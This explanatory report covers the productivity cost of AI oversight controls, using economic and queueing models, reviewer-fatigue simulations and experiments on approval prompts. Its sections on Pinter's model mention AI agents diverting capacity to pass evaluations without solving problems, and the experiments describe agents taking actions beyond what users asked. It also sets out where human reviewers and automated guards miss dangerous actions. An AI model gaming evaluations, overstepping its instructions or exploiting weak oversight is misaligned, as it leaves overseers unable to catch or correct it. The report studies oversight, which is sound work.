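# What AI Oversight Controls Cost Companies in Productivity

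## What the controls are and what counts as their cost

An oversight control is any step that lets a person or a program check, stop or correct what an AI system does. Companies that use AI for drafting, coding, customer service or payments add such controls, which take time and money. Much of the case for AI at work rests on hours saved, so the hours spent overseeing it directly affect whether it saves the company money. They also affect safety, because people who find a control too burdensome may start to approve work without examining it properly (rubber-stamping) or move their work to AI tools that their employer has not approved (shadow AI). Either way, the company still spends time and money on the control but loses much of the protection.

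### Approval gates, human review and automated monitoring

An approval gate is a point at which an AI system must get permission before its action or output goes ahead. Gates matter most for AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out a task over many steps and can change other systems along the way. An accounts department might let an agent pay small invoices on its own but require a manager to approve any payment above a set amount. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes large payments and the deletion of a database among its examples of actions that call for approval.

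In human review, a person examines AI output before or after someone uses it. For example, a marketing employee has a language model draft an email to customers, and a colleague in the legal department checks the draft for claims the company cannot support. Gates and review often go together, since the person at the gate should examine the output before approving it. But either can happen without the other, as when a manager approves a payment without opening the invoice, or an auditor reads a sample of last month's AI-written letters without having delayed any of them.

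Automated monitoring is software, often another AI model, that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions. For example, it might scan every reply that a customer-service chatbot writes and block any that contains another customer's account details. IMDA calls such software "guardrails". It lists logging separately. Logging records an agent's actions and decisions so that people can later reconstruct what happened, but it doesn't stop any action as it happens.

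Companies can require a person to approve every action, have a person only observe and audit later, or choose something in between. IMDA warns that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale. In practice, people have stayed closely involved. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before an intervention and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. The 74% doesn't measure how many outputs people read, because human evaluation can mean judging a system as a whole.

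### Why companies have them

The most obvious reason for these controls is to prevent errors. Amazon's shopping site failed several times in a single week in March 2026, once for six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relayed a Financial Times report that an Amazon executive had emailed staff about new safeguards. One was an approval gate that would require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon disputed the story, saying that it had no such requirement, that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that none involved AI-written code. The episode is therefore weak evidence that AI caused the outages, and neither account measures how a sign-off rule would affect the productivity of the engineers who had to operate it.

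Liability is another reason for controls, and it can justify one that catches very few errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors are expensive, assumes that accountability for errors rests with the human reviewers or the organisation that deploys the AI. Nobody can meet the duty to review by blaming the software. A reviewer's signature therefore establishes in advance who is accountable for a document, whether or not the reviewer finds any errors.

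Regulated firms must also show auditors how an output was produced and who took responsibility for it. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested AI tools on six document-heavy workflows of the kind that financial firms run daily. Ahuja lists recorded human attestation, a person's statement on file that they checked the work, among the requirements for putting a tool into production.

The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, education, biometric identification and access to essential services, and AI inside products already covered by safety law. *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use. Overseers must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation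 bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine produces. For biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, to monitor how the system runs, and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Outside the biometric rule, neither Article 26 nor Article 14 requires a person to approve every output. Article 14 requires oversight measures proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so having a person approve every output is one way to comply, and probably the most expensive.

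These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out which systems fall under which date, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates. As of December 2026, the Act's high-risk oversight duty therefore does not yet apply to anyone, and companies' spending on oversight so far has been in preparation or for other reasons.

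### The parts of the cost

The cost of a control can have six parts: reviewer time, waiting, interruption, false blocks, computing, and use that never happens.

Reviewer time is the share of outputs that somebody must read, multiplied by the minutes each one takes. That share depends on more than the AI's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Ahuja found a wider gap between designs. If a tool does not indicate how confident it is, reviewers have no basis for skipping anything and must check 100% of its output. When the tool had to cite its sources and state a confidence for each item, the share fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1% tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations.

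Waiting comes from a shortage of reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* puts the constraint as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

Here V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each output needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. Suppose a team produces 20 reports a week, each needs 20 minutes of review, and the only reviewer has five hours a week. The team needs 400 minutes of review time and has 300, so the backlog grows by five reports a week for as long as the AI keeps drafting at that rate. The team can find more reviewer time, let the reports wait, or shorten the review. *Flow-by-Flow* cites some evidence on shorter reviews from research on patent offices, which found that examiners who received fewer hours per application after a promotion searched less, granted more patents, and granted patents of lower average validity.

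Approval requests interrupt whoever has to answer them. An engineer who gets one in the middle of other work must stop, read it, decide, and then pick up where they left off. A log of the request will record the seconds before the engineer clicks, but not the minutes spent getting back into the earlier work.

A false block occurs when a control stops a harmless action or output. In one of Ahuja's test workflows, the AI screened the parties named in a subscription document against a reference list of 36 entries. The list included deliberate near-misses, such as "Ltd" for "Limited" and surnames in different transliterations. Ahuja treats a missed match as a regulatory incident and a false match as an operational cost, because someone has to investigate and clear the name.

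Computing is the cost that companies are billed for. A program that checks an AI system uses processing time and often delays the result. When Ahuja had tools review and correct their own output, the average run time rose from 9.7 to 22.1 seconds, and Ahuja found no gain in accuracy. In *Counting the Bandages*, an essay on measuring the time that AI saves, Lijo (2026) recommends recording the computing cost separately, in money, because companies differ in how much they would pay to save a minute.

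Finally, controls can reduce productivity by discouraging people from using AI. An employee who knows that an AI draft will need two sign-offs may write the text without AI, and a manager may never propose an automation that would have to pass a committee. These lost hours are the hardest to measure because no timestamp records them.

### Checking and rework

People who complain about the time they spend on AI output usually mean two things at once: reading it and fixing it. Fixing a bad output is a cost of the AI's errors. Reading a good one, only to learn that it was good, is a cost of oversight. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's comparison of AI models with experienced professionals on realistic work tasks, keeps the two apart in its formula for the expected time of a task when a professional tries the AI once and redoes the work if the result falls short:

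expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the time the model takes, R is the time an expert takes to review the result, H is the time the expert would take to do the task alone, and w is the share of tasks on which expert graders preferred the model's work to a human's. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. For GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, w was 39% and M was about four and a half minutes. The expected total is roughly 360 minutes, of which 109 are review and 246 are rework. Counting both as oversight would give 355 minutes a task, more than three times the review time. The distinction also matters for planning, because a better model reduces rework but doesn't shorten the 109 minutes of review unless reviewers change how they work.

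Both numbers are rough. The formula assumes a complete redo whenever graders preferred the human's version, but they most often judged GPT-5's losing entries acceptable though weaker, so 246 minutes is probably too high. The 109 minutes is the time graders spent on a question when they first saw it, used here as an estimate of review time in an office, which may be different.

Some time is hard to classify. Reading bad drafts helps catch problems, but it still counts as checking because a reviewer cannot know beforehand which drafts are sound. If a reviewer rejects a sound draft, the time spent rewriting it counts as oversight because it results from a false block.

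### What would have happened anyway

Companies already reviewed work before they used AI. A supervisor read the junior analyst's report, usually after the analyst had read it over. *GDPval* acknowledges that such review "would commonly occur" for its tasks but leaves it out of its calculations. Its 109 minutes are therefore the total checking time, whereas a company needs to know the incremental oversight cost, which is the time, delay, money and lost output due to a control, beyond what checking would have required if a human had done the same work.

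Lijo makes the general case for counting this way. On what Lijo calls the ledger view, time saved is the difference between two whole workflows, one with the tool and one without, each followed until somebody uses the result. Lijo contrasts this with the stopwatch view, which counts only the time a clock records during the task. For oversight, the ledger view means subtracting the review a human draft would have had from the review the AI draft gets. The difference can be negative if the AI's drafts are easier to check than the ones they replaced.

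For the team with 20 reports a week in the earlier example, AI drafting saves 60 minutes per report after subtracting the time spent repairing bad drafts. Checking an AI draft takes 20 minutes, 8 of which the team would have spent reviewing a human draft anyway.

| | Per report | Per week (20 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting time saved | 60 min | 20 h |
| Checking the AI draft | 20 min | 6 h 40 min |
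| Review a human draft would have had | 8 min | 2 h 40 min |
| Incremental oversight cost | 12 min | 4 h |
| Saving after oversight | 48 min | 16 h |

Oversight reduces the gain by a fifth. A manager who forgot to subtract the time spent on the old reviews would put the cost at 6 hours 40 minutes, a third of the gain, and might well decide that the control was the problem.

The sum leaves out delay. Four extra hours of reading is modest labour, but if the reviewer reads only on Fridays, a report that the AI finished on Monday morning waits four days for a 20-minute review. Nobody will mind that delay for a monthly summary, but for a bid due on Wednesday it costs more than all the reading.

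It also leaves out the errors that checking catches. Without them, not checking at all looks best, because dropping the review raises the weekly saving from 16 hours to 22 hours 40 minutes. In a thought experiment, Lijo gives two analysts the same AI draft of a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One compares the draft with the company filings behind it, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other only reads it and finishes in six, but leaves the wrong figures for someone to find and correct later. Lijo suggests working out how large the loss from a missed error must be to justify the check. In the team's case, suppose the 20-minute check catches one error a week that an 8-minute read would have missed. The extra four hours of checking are worthwhile if that error would have taken more than four hours to put right later. That seems likely for a wrong figure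 in a loan application and unlikely for a clumsy sentence in an internal memo.

### Why company accounts rarely show the cost

Ahuja calls the amount of AI output that a human must still check "measurable and rarely measured". Mann (2026), in *The AI productivity illusion*, gives an example from an unnamed software company that gave generative AI to 2,800 sales and marketing employees. Output rose quickly. The brand team added a step to review tone and claims, and the legal team added another. Messages took longer to send on average, and unfinished work piled up between departments. The company's dashboards still showed a 6% productivity gain in some functions, because they counted messages and documents per employee but left out review time and the resulting queues. Win rates over the same period were flat or falling. Mann gives no data that an outsider could check, and the large number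 of unwanted messages probably hurt sales more than the reviews did, so we can't use the case to estimate how much the two review steps reduced productivity.

Other firms could keep their books the same way. The licence for a monitoring tool has its own line in a budget, but a reviewer's 20 minutes are included in a salary that the company would have paid anyway. The department that drafts saves time while the department that approves spends it on checking, and the two may never compare figures. Companies can ask employees how many hours they spend checking, but the answers are estimates of the whole 20 minutes, including the 8 that a human draft would have needed. A company that never timed its reviews of human drafts cannot measure those 8 minutes once AI is writing every draft.

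## Economic models of when checking AI output pays

A company that never timed its old reviews can't calculate the cost of oversight from its records, but it can still work out when checking AI output is worthwhile, and for whom. Several models published in 2026 attempt this. They don't measure how long a company's reviews take, but they can show which error rates, stakes and workloads justify checking, and when a sensible person would skip it.

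### The worker's choice

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model an employee who can do a task by hand or hand it to an AI. The employee chooses d, the probability of delegating the task, and s, the effort spent checking the AI's output. Both run from 0 to 1. An employee who finds an error redoes the task by hand. The chance that the task ends in success is

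p(d, s) = (1 − d) × p_w + d × p_a + d × (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

Here p_w is the chance that the worker gets the task right unaided, p_a is the chance that the AI does, and φ(s) is the probability that checking with effort s exposes an AI error. Success can come from the worker's own attempt, from a correct AI output, or from an AI error that the worker catches and then repairs. The cost to the worker is

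cost(d, s) = d × [C_v(s) + C_a + φ(s) × (1 − p_a) × C_w] + (1 − d) × C_w

C_w is the effort of doing the task by hand, C_a is the cost of running the AI, and C_v(s) is the cost of checking. The last term in the square brackets is rework, which the formula counts separately from checking, as *GDPval* does.

The worker gains b_W when the task succeeds and loses ℓ_W when it fails. Whether to check depends on what Huang and colleagues call the verification surplus:

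Φ(s) = (1 − p_a) × [(b_W + ℓ_W) × p_w − C_w] × φ(s) − C_v(s)

The term in square brackets is the value to the worker of catching an error. It equals the difference in value between success and failure, multiplied by the chance that a second attempt works, minus the effort of that attempt. The worker gains this value only if the AI has made an error and the worker finds it. The final term is the effort of checking. A worker checks only if some level of checking effort makes the surplus positive.

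The firm has separate stakes in success (b_I) and failure (ℓ_I), and it bears only a fraction ξ of the worker's effort. In the paper's default setting, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker's stakes are 8 for success and 6 for failure, the firm's are 14 and 12, and ξ is 0.3. The AI costs nothing to run, and checking its output takes effort s. Doing the task by hand takes effort 5 × (1 − β), where β is the worker's efficiency at the task. A separate parameter, α, measures the worker's ability to check, and the chance of finding an error is φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs).

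For a worker with β = 0.5 who would spend 2.5 units of effort doing the task by hand, the surplus is 2.8 × φ(s) − s. If the worker's checking ability is 0.1, the first unit of checking effort returns only 0.56 units, less than the effort spent, so the worker doesn't check at all. The worker still benefits from delegating, saving 2.5 units of effort and losing 1.4 from a ten-percentage-point drop in the chance of success, for a net gain of 1.1. Success is worth almost twice as much to the firm. It loses 2.6 units from the lower success rate, gains 0.75 from the saved effort, and ends up 1.85 units worse off than without AI.

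A worker with a checking ability of 1, by contrast, keeps checking until more effort would return less than it costs, which happens at an effort of about 0.68. This worker catches 58% of the AI's errors, the success rate rises to 80%, and the firm gains about 1.7 units. The table shows both cases and two in between, calculated from the same formulas.

| Checking ability (α) | Checking effort (s) | Chance of success | Worker's gain over no AI | Firm's gain over no AI |
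|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 65% | +1.10 | −1.85 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 69% | +1.17 | −0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 76% | +1.55 | +0.59 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 80% | +2.03 | +1.73 |

The worker starts checking the AI's output at an ability of about 0.18, but the firm doesn't break even until ability reaches about 0.37. Between those values, the worker genuinely checks the output, but the firm would still have done better without the AI.

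Rubber-stamping can therefore be rational. The worker in the model rubber-stamps because they know exactly how often the AI fails and correctly decide that looking for the failures isn't worth the effort, not because they are tired, lazy or too trusting of machines. If some real rubber-stamping has this cause, training people to resist automation bias won't prevent it.

Ordering workers to check harder may not help either. If the firm could force the worker with an ability of 0.1 to check at full effort, that worker would catch one AI error in six, and the firm would still be 1.06 units worse off than without AI. The firm's best policy for this worker is to keep the task manual. Huang and colleagues also consider paying workers a reward of 0.2 per unit of observable checking effort. This lowers the ability at which checking starts from about 0.18 to 0.14, so the weakest checkers, including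 this worker, still wouldn't check.

A more accurate AI can also leave the firm worse off. For example, a faster worker with β = 0.75 and a checking ability of 0.1 does the task by hand when the AI is 65% accurate, because the AI's extra errors would outweigh the saved effort. If the AI's accuracy rises to 70%, the worker is better off delegating the task and checking nothing. The success rate then drops from 75% to 70%, and the firm loses about 0.9 units. This happens only with workers near the point of switching. A worker who already delegates everything without checking passes on fewer errors when the AI improves.

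These results depend on invented numbers. Huang and colleagues chose the defaults to make the switches between regimes visible, and other values would move every threshold. They also fit the model to one clinician in a set of chest X-ray readings, where a case counted as a success only if all 14 findings matched the experts' labels. Working alone, the clinician succeeded on 17 of 38 cases and the AI on 14. The clinician with the AI succeeded on 15 and took about a third less time per case than without it. According to the fitted model, checking took up about nine-tenths of the clinician's time with the AI and caught 9% of the AI's errors. But the 9% is based on a single case, the difference between 14 successes and 15. Huang and colleagues present this as an illustration of how to fit the model and don't claim that it tests the theory.

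### Paying for accuracy

Giving the worker in the model a larger stake through bonuses for correct work becomes extremely expensive as the AI improves. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that if the AI errs with probability p and pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the expected payment needed to sustain any given level of effort is at least some constant divided by p. Their theorem generalises a 2025 result by Bastani and Cachon.

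Motivating a reviewer costs more as AI errors become rarer, because the reviewer's effort changes the outcome only when the AI has made an error. Suppose the AI errs with probability p, and a reviewer who exerts effort e catches a fraction e of the errors at a personal cost of e²/2. If the firm pays a reward R for each correct output, the reviewer's best choice is e = R × p. To get half effort, the firm must offer a reward of 5 when the AI errs one time in ten, and 50 when it errs one time in a hundred. The firm pays that reward on nearly every output, because nearly every output is correct anyway, yet the effort costs the reviewer only 0.125. More elaborate bonus schemes slow the growth in the firm's cost but don't stop it.

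To fix this, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error and the reviewer earns a bonus of 10 for correcting one, the reviewer's best choice is again half effort, whatever the AI's own error rate. The bonus then costs the firm an average of 0.25 per output. However, someone has to create the planted errors, and the scheme works only if reviewers can't tell them from real ones.

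The theorem applies less directly to office work than to piecework such as data labelling. It assumes that payment can't fall below zero, which rules out fines. A salaried reviewer who could be dismissed or sued over a missed error faces something like a fine, and a large but rarely imposed penalty can be a cheap incentive for the employer. But this works only if someone eventually discovers the error and traces it to the reviewer.

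### Cheap automation and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend the problem from one worker to a whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) They argue that the cost of automating a task falls quickly while the cost of verifying the result doesn't, so companies will deploy more and more AI work that nobody can afford to check.

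Their model ranks tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. The two cost curves are

cost to automate task i = i / K

cost to verify task i = w × t(i) / S

K stands for computing power and reusable knowledge. In the second formula, w is an expert's wage, S is the expert's stock of experience, and t(i) is the time before an error in the task would come to light. That time can be milliseconds for faulty code that a compiler rejects, or years for a bad investment. A firm automates a task when the first cost is below the wage. It can afford to verify the task when the second cost is below B, the most it will pay for safety on that task.

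As K grows, every task eventually becomes cheap to automate, but nothing in the second formula falls as K rises. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". Firms still deploy AI for these tasks because they keep the gains while other people bear part of the harm. Catalini and colleagues add that automation reduces experience. People learn to judge work by doing it, so if AI takes over the junior tasks, S falls and verification becomes more expensive.

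The conclusion follows from the formulas, but several of the premises are weak. One is the definition of verification. In the model, a check that becomes measurable, such as an automated test of a program, stops counting as verification and becomes part of execution, so verification includes only the checks that machines can't do. A company that replaces an hour of reading code with a test suite has cut its oversight cost, but Catalini and colleagues would record the saving as automation. Their verification curve can therefore stay flat while a company's oversight cost falls.

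They also treat verification as a period of liability, so the cost they measure rises with how long an error could stay hidden. On this measure, a 20-minute review becomes very expensive if the mistakes it might miss would take two years to surface. This is a reasonable way to price risk, but it is a poor guide to how much working time a control uses.

Catalini and colleagues reject having one AI check another as a solution because they assume a large penalty for errors that both systems share. Shared blind spots are a real concern, but nobody has estimated how large that penalty should be. The model also treats wages and the safety budget, B, as fixed. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that liability law or insurance could raise B, and that better logs and monitoring tools could shorten the time before errors surface. Either change would let firms verify more, so the forecast of a widening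 gap assumes that verification does not improve.

Some evidence supports the claim about lost experience. The paper cites Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. But a decline in employment doesn't show that anyone has become worse at checking AI output.

The two-curve argument is most convincing for work that has no automatic test and whose errors surface late, such as legal advice or business strategy. The figures in *GDPval* also support the argument for professional documents, where a better model reduces rework but doesn't shorten the review. The argument is much weaker for code with good tests.

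### Whether owners buy too little verification

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to do too little verification, because a firm that skips it doesn't pay for all the resulting damage. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, finds that firms don't necessarily verify too little.

In Pinter's model, AI agents divide their computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem, that raises their score on some measure of success. Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests of a coding agent's work, that makes the unauthorised task less rewarding. Each owner buys verification until buying more would be unprofitable at current wages. But when all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, the firms compete for the same fixed number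 of workers, and wages rise. Higher wages make the agents' useful work less profitable, so each owner gets less from verification than expected. If that were the only effect, owners would be buying slightly too much verification, and a small coordinated cut would leave people better off.

Pinter then adds a shared risk. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the more likely a common loss that hits every firm. No single owner takes full account of that risk, so owners tend to verify too little, as in Catalini and colleagues' account. Which effect is larger depends on numbers that Pinter doesn't claim to know. A firmer result is that, starting from what owners would choose for themselves, moving a little money from AI capacity to verification raises welfare, even where adding verification without cutting capacity would not.

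The wage effect operates across a whole economy with a fixed labour supply, so it gives no single company a reason to check less. Verification in this model also costs money but takes none of a reviewer's time, so it is closer to automated monitoring than to human review. Still, Pinter shows that harm to outsiders doesn't by itself prove that companies check too little.

### Waiting for a reviewer

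The models so far count effort and money and leave out delay. The condition from *Flow-by-Flow*, that the review work arriving must not exceed the reviewers' time, tells a company only whether its backlog will grow for ever. A team can meet that condition comfortably on paper and still keep people waiting for days. The simplest formula in queueing theory shows why:

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

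The average time runs from the moment a request arrives until its review is finished. Capacity is the number of reviews that one reviewer can complete in a day, and arrivals are the requests that come in per day. With a capacity of 10:

| Requests per day | Share of capacity in use | Average time to a finished review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day |
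| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days |

Going from 5 requests a day to 9 less than doubles the work but makes the average time five times as long. At 10 or more, the queue keeps growing. Delay climbs this way because requests come at irregular intervals and some take longer than others. The reviewer can't save an idle hour for an afternoon when six requests come at once. The less spare capacity the reviewer has, the longer it takes to catch up, and the more likely it is that another bunch of requests will arrive first.

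AI drafting tools increase the amount of work that needs review without adding reviewers. A reviewer who is busy half the day has room for 80% more work, but an answer that used to take a couple of hours would then take a day.

The formula assumes one reviewer, random arrivals and review times that vary a good deal around their average. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general version, in which the average wait before a review begins is

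wait = u / (1 − u) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average review time

Here u is the share of capacity in use and c² measures how much review times vary. If c² is 1, adding the review time to the wait gives the simple formula above. If every review took the same time, c² would be 0 and the wait would halve. A few very long reviews increase the wait sharply.

Bartolucci and Vivo are concerned with those long cases. AI work usually needs only a short review, but occasionally an error slips through and requires a large repair later. Suppose a task takes exactly an hour by hand. With AI it takes 20 minutes of review, plus ten hours of repair in one case out of twenty. The average human time per task falls from 60 minutes to 50. But if a task arrives every two hours on average, the average wait before anyone starts on it rises from 30 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes, so tasks take longer to finish on average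 even though people spend less time working on them.

The comparison reverses when the team is close to overload. If tasks arrive at 98% of the rate the team could handle by hand, the wait is about 24 hours without AI and 15 with it, because near capacity even a small saving per task shortens the wait considerably. AI can also stop the queue from growing when a team is already falling behind, provided that review plus expected repairs take less time than manual work and enough of the tasks go through the AI. If work in this example arrived 10% faster than the team could handle by hand, at least 55% of it would have to go through the AI to stop the queue from growing.

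Bartolucci and Vivo derive a second reason for reviewers to rubber-stamp drafts. Ten more minutes on one draft delays every task behind it, so careful reading holds up more work as the queue grows. A busy reviewer does best by letting more low- and medium-risk drafts through unread and spending less time on the risky ones too. Scrutiny therefore falls when the volume of AI output is highest. The reviewer is behaving sensibly, as in the model of Huang and colleagues, but here the cause is the queue, which more reviewers or fewer requests would shorten.

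Adding a second reviewer moves the steep part of the curve but doesn't remove it. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) simulates software teams and finds that waiting time also grows steeply as two reviewers approach full use. The simulated waits follow a standard queueing approximation, which confirms that the program works as intended but is not evidence about real teams.

A company can also control how much work reaches its reviewers. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes systems in which the AI decides the clear cases and refers the rest to people. Only the referred cases then count towards the limit in *Flow-by-Flow*. When there are too few reviewers, the system tolerates a higher error rate so that the AI refers fewer cases and queues are shorter. This would simply make the system less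 safe if reviewers gave each referred case the same attention however many they received.

### Tired reviewers

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption. Turan models an approval gate for a coding agent, where a program called a guard scores each proposed action for risk, lets the low scores through and sends the rest to a person. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, falls as requests accumulate:

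r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The load ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything up to C requests. Each further request lowers reliability by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 100% at the 25th request, 80% at the 35th, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onward.

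A dangerous action can now get through because the guard never referred it or because the reviewer was too tired to notice the danger. Referring more actions reduces the first kind of miss and increases the second. Turan ran the model on 125 actions, 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking, to find what share of actions to refer so that the fewest dangerous ones got through.

| Reviewer capacity (requests) | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard refers everything |
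|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

As the share of actions referred to a reviewer grows, safety rises and then falls because the reviewer gets tired. Past the peak, a company pays for more review and gets less protection. Turan treats letting through the most dangerous kind of action as 50 times as bad as a needless referral, and if reviewers never tired, the best policy under that weighting would be to refer almost everything.

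The fatigue curve is an assumption. Turan chose its slope and floor, simulated the reviewer, and says the inverted U follows directly from that choice. It is well documented that people tire of approving things, but nobody has fitted this formula to real reviewers. The formula unrealistically assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, so the true miss rates would be higher. It also assumes that load only accumulates, so a lunch break or a night's sleep does nothing to restore attention. The formula might fit quite well for a gate that sends someone 80 requests in an afternoon, but probably not for one that spreads them over two weeks.

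The figures also depend on the test set. Turan chose hard cases for it and labelled them alone. Three simulated reviewers, each a language model playing a different temperament, agreed only moderately on which of the actions were risky. The order of the list seems to matter too. With a capacity of 10, the formula gives an average reliability of about 39% over 125 requests. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the list, about 61% of them would get through when the guard refers everything, rather than the 69% in the table. So part of the apparent harm from referring everything probably comes from dangerous actions that happened to be late in the list, when the simulated reviewer was already tired. A company shouldn't adopt 64% as a target. To find its own best share, it would need to know how quickly its reviewers tire and how well they recover.

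## Controlled experiments on people who check AI and people who are watched

Turan had to assume how quickly reviewers tire. In a controlled experiment, the experimenter decides what reviewers see and knows which requests are harmful, so they can count how many harmful requests get through and sometimes time each decision. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 do this for people who check an AI system. Others test how people behave when someone can see how much they rely on AI, or when an AI judges their work.

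### One dangerous command in a coding session

For a coding study described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers answered permission prompts in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They stopped the command 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic's auto mode, in which a separate program screens each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

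Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers stopped only six that auto mode would have allowed. A company that used both checks would have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 with auto mode alone, so human review would have raised the share caught by about half a percentage point. But auto mode still let 11% of the commands through, as the developer Simon Willison noted.

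Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, though testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor placed the command at random. Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because about 83% of the dangerous commands would still have got through if rest breaks had kept everyone at the early rate. Turan assumed that even an exhausted reviewer would catch 20%, which is more than these testers caught early in a session.

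Engineers at work would probably catch more than 13.6%. The testers had no code of their own to lose and faced no consequences for approving a destructive command. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether people become more careful after a near miss. Anthropic sells the product that contains the automated check, and it published the result to explain why it was making that check the default. The counts may well be right, but an independent test would be more persuasive.

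The experiment leaves out nearly all of the productivity lost to checking. Anthropic doesn't report how long testers spent on each prompt or how long they needed to get back into their work. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused, even though a check that refused every command would have scored 100%.

### How long an approval takes

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed each decision and counted false blocks. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each from an AI agent. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file with a harmless name, but it built the file from the raw invoices. The recipient and the tool are both permitted,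 so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

Twenty volunteers used each of four displays. The first briefly described the agent's action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a full log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but combined the relevant steps into one statement of what the action would do.

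| Display | Median time per decision | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 8.3% | 27.3 |
| Exact details added | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 10.0% | 31.6 |
| Restriction and full log added | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 12.5% | 44.3 |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 14.2% | 43.0 |

Compared with the short description, the last display doubled the time per decision and cut harmful approvals by more than half. Volunteers also refused more harmless requests and found the work more demanding.

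Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, and a company would stop using an agent with that rate. If ten requests in a thousand were harmful, and the times and error rates stayed the same, replacing the short description with the last display would stop about three more harmful actions per thousand requests. It would also add about 4.7 hours of reviewers' time and 58 false blocks. For each extra harmful action stopped, reviewers would spend about an hour and a half more reading, and someone would have to sort out 19 more false blocks. That would be worthwhile if the action would have leaked customer records, but not if it would have sent a meeting invitation to the wrong colleague.

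The comparison between the last two displays is less certain. After adjusting for differences between scenarios and volunteers, Hossain and colleagues estimate a 7.9 percentage point reduction in harmful approvals, with a plausible range from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. They have somewhat better evidence that stating the consequence shortens each decision by about five seconds.

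Having the AI ask for permission less often is another way to save time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving emails, travel and errands. The tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions.

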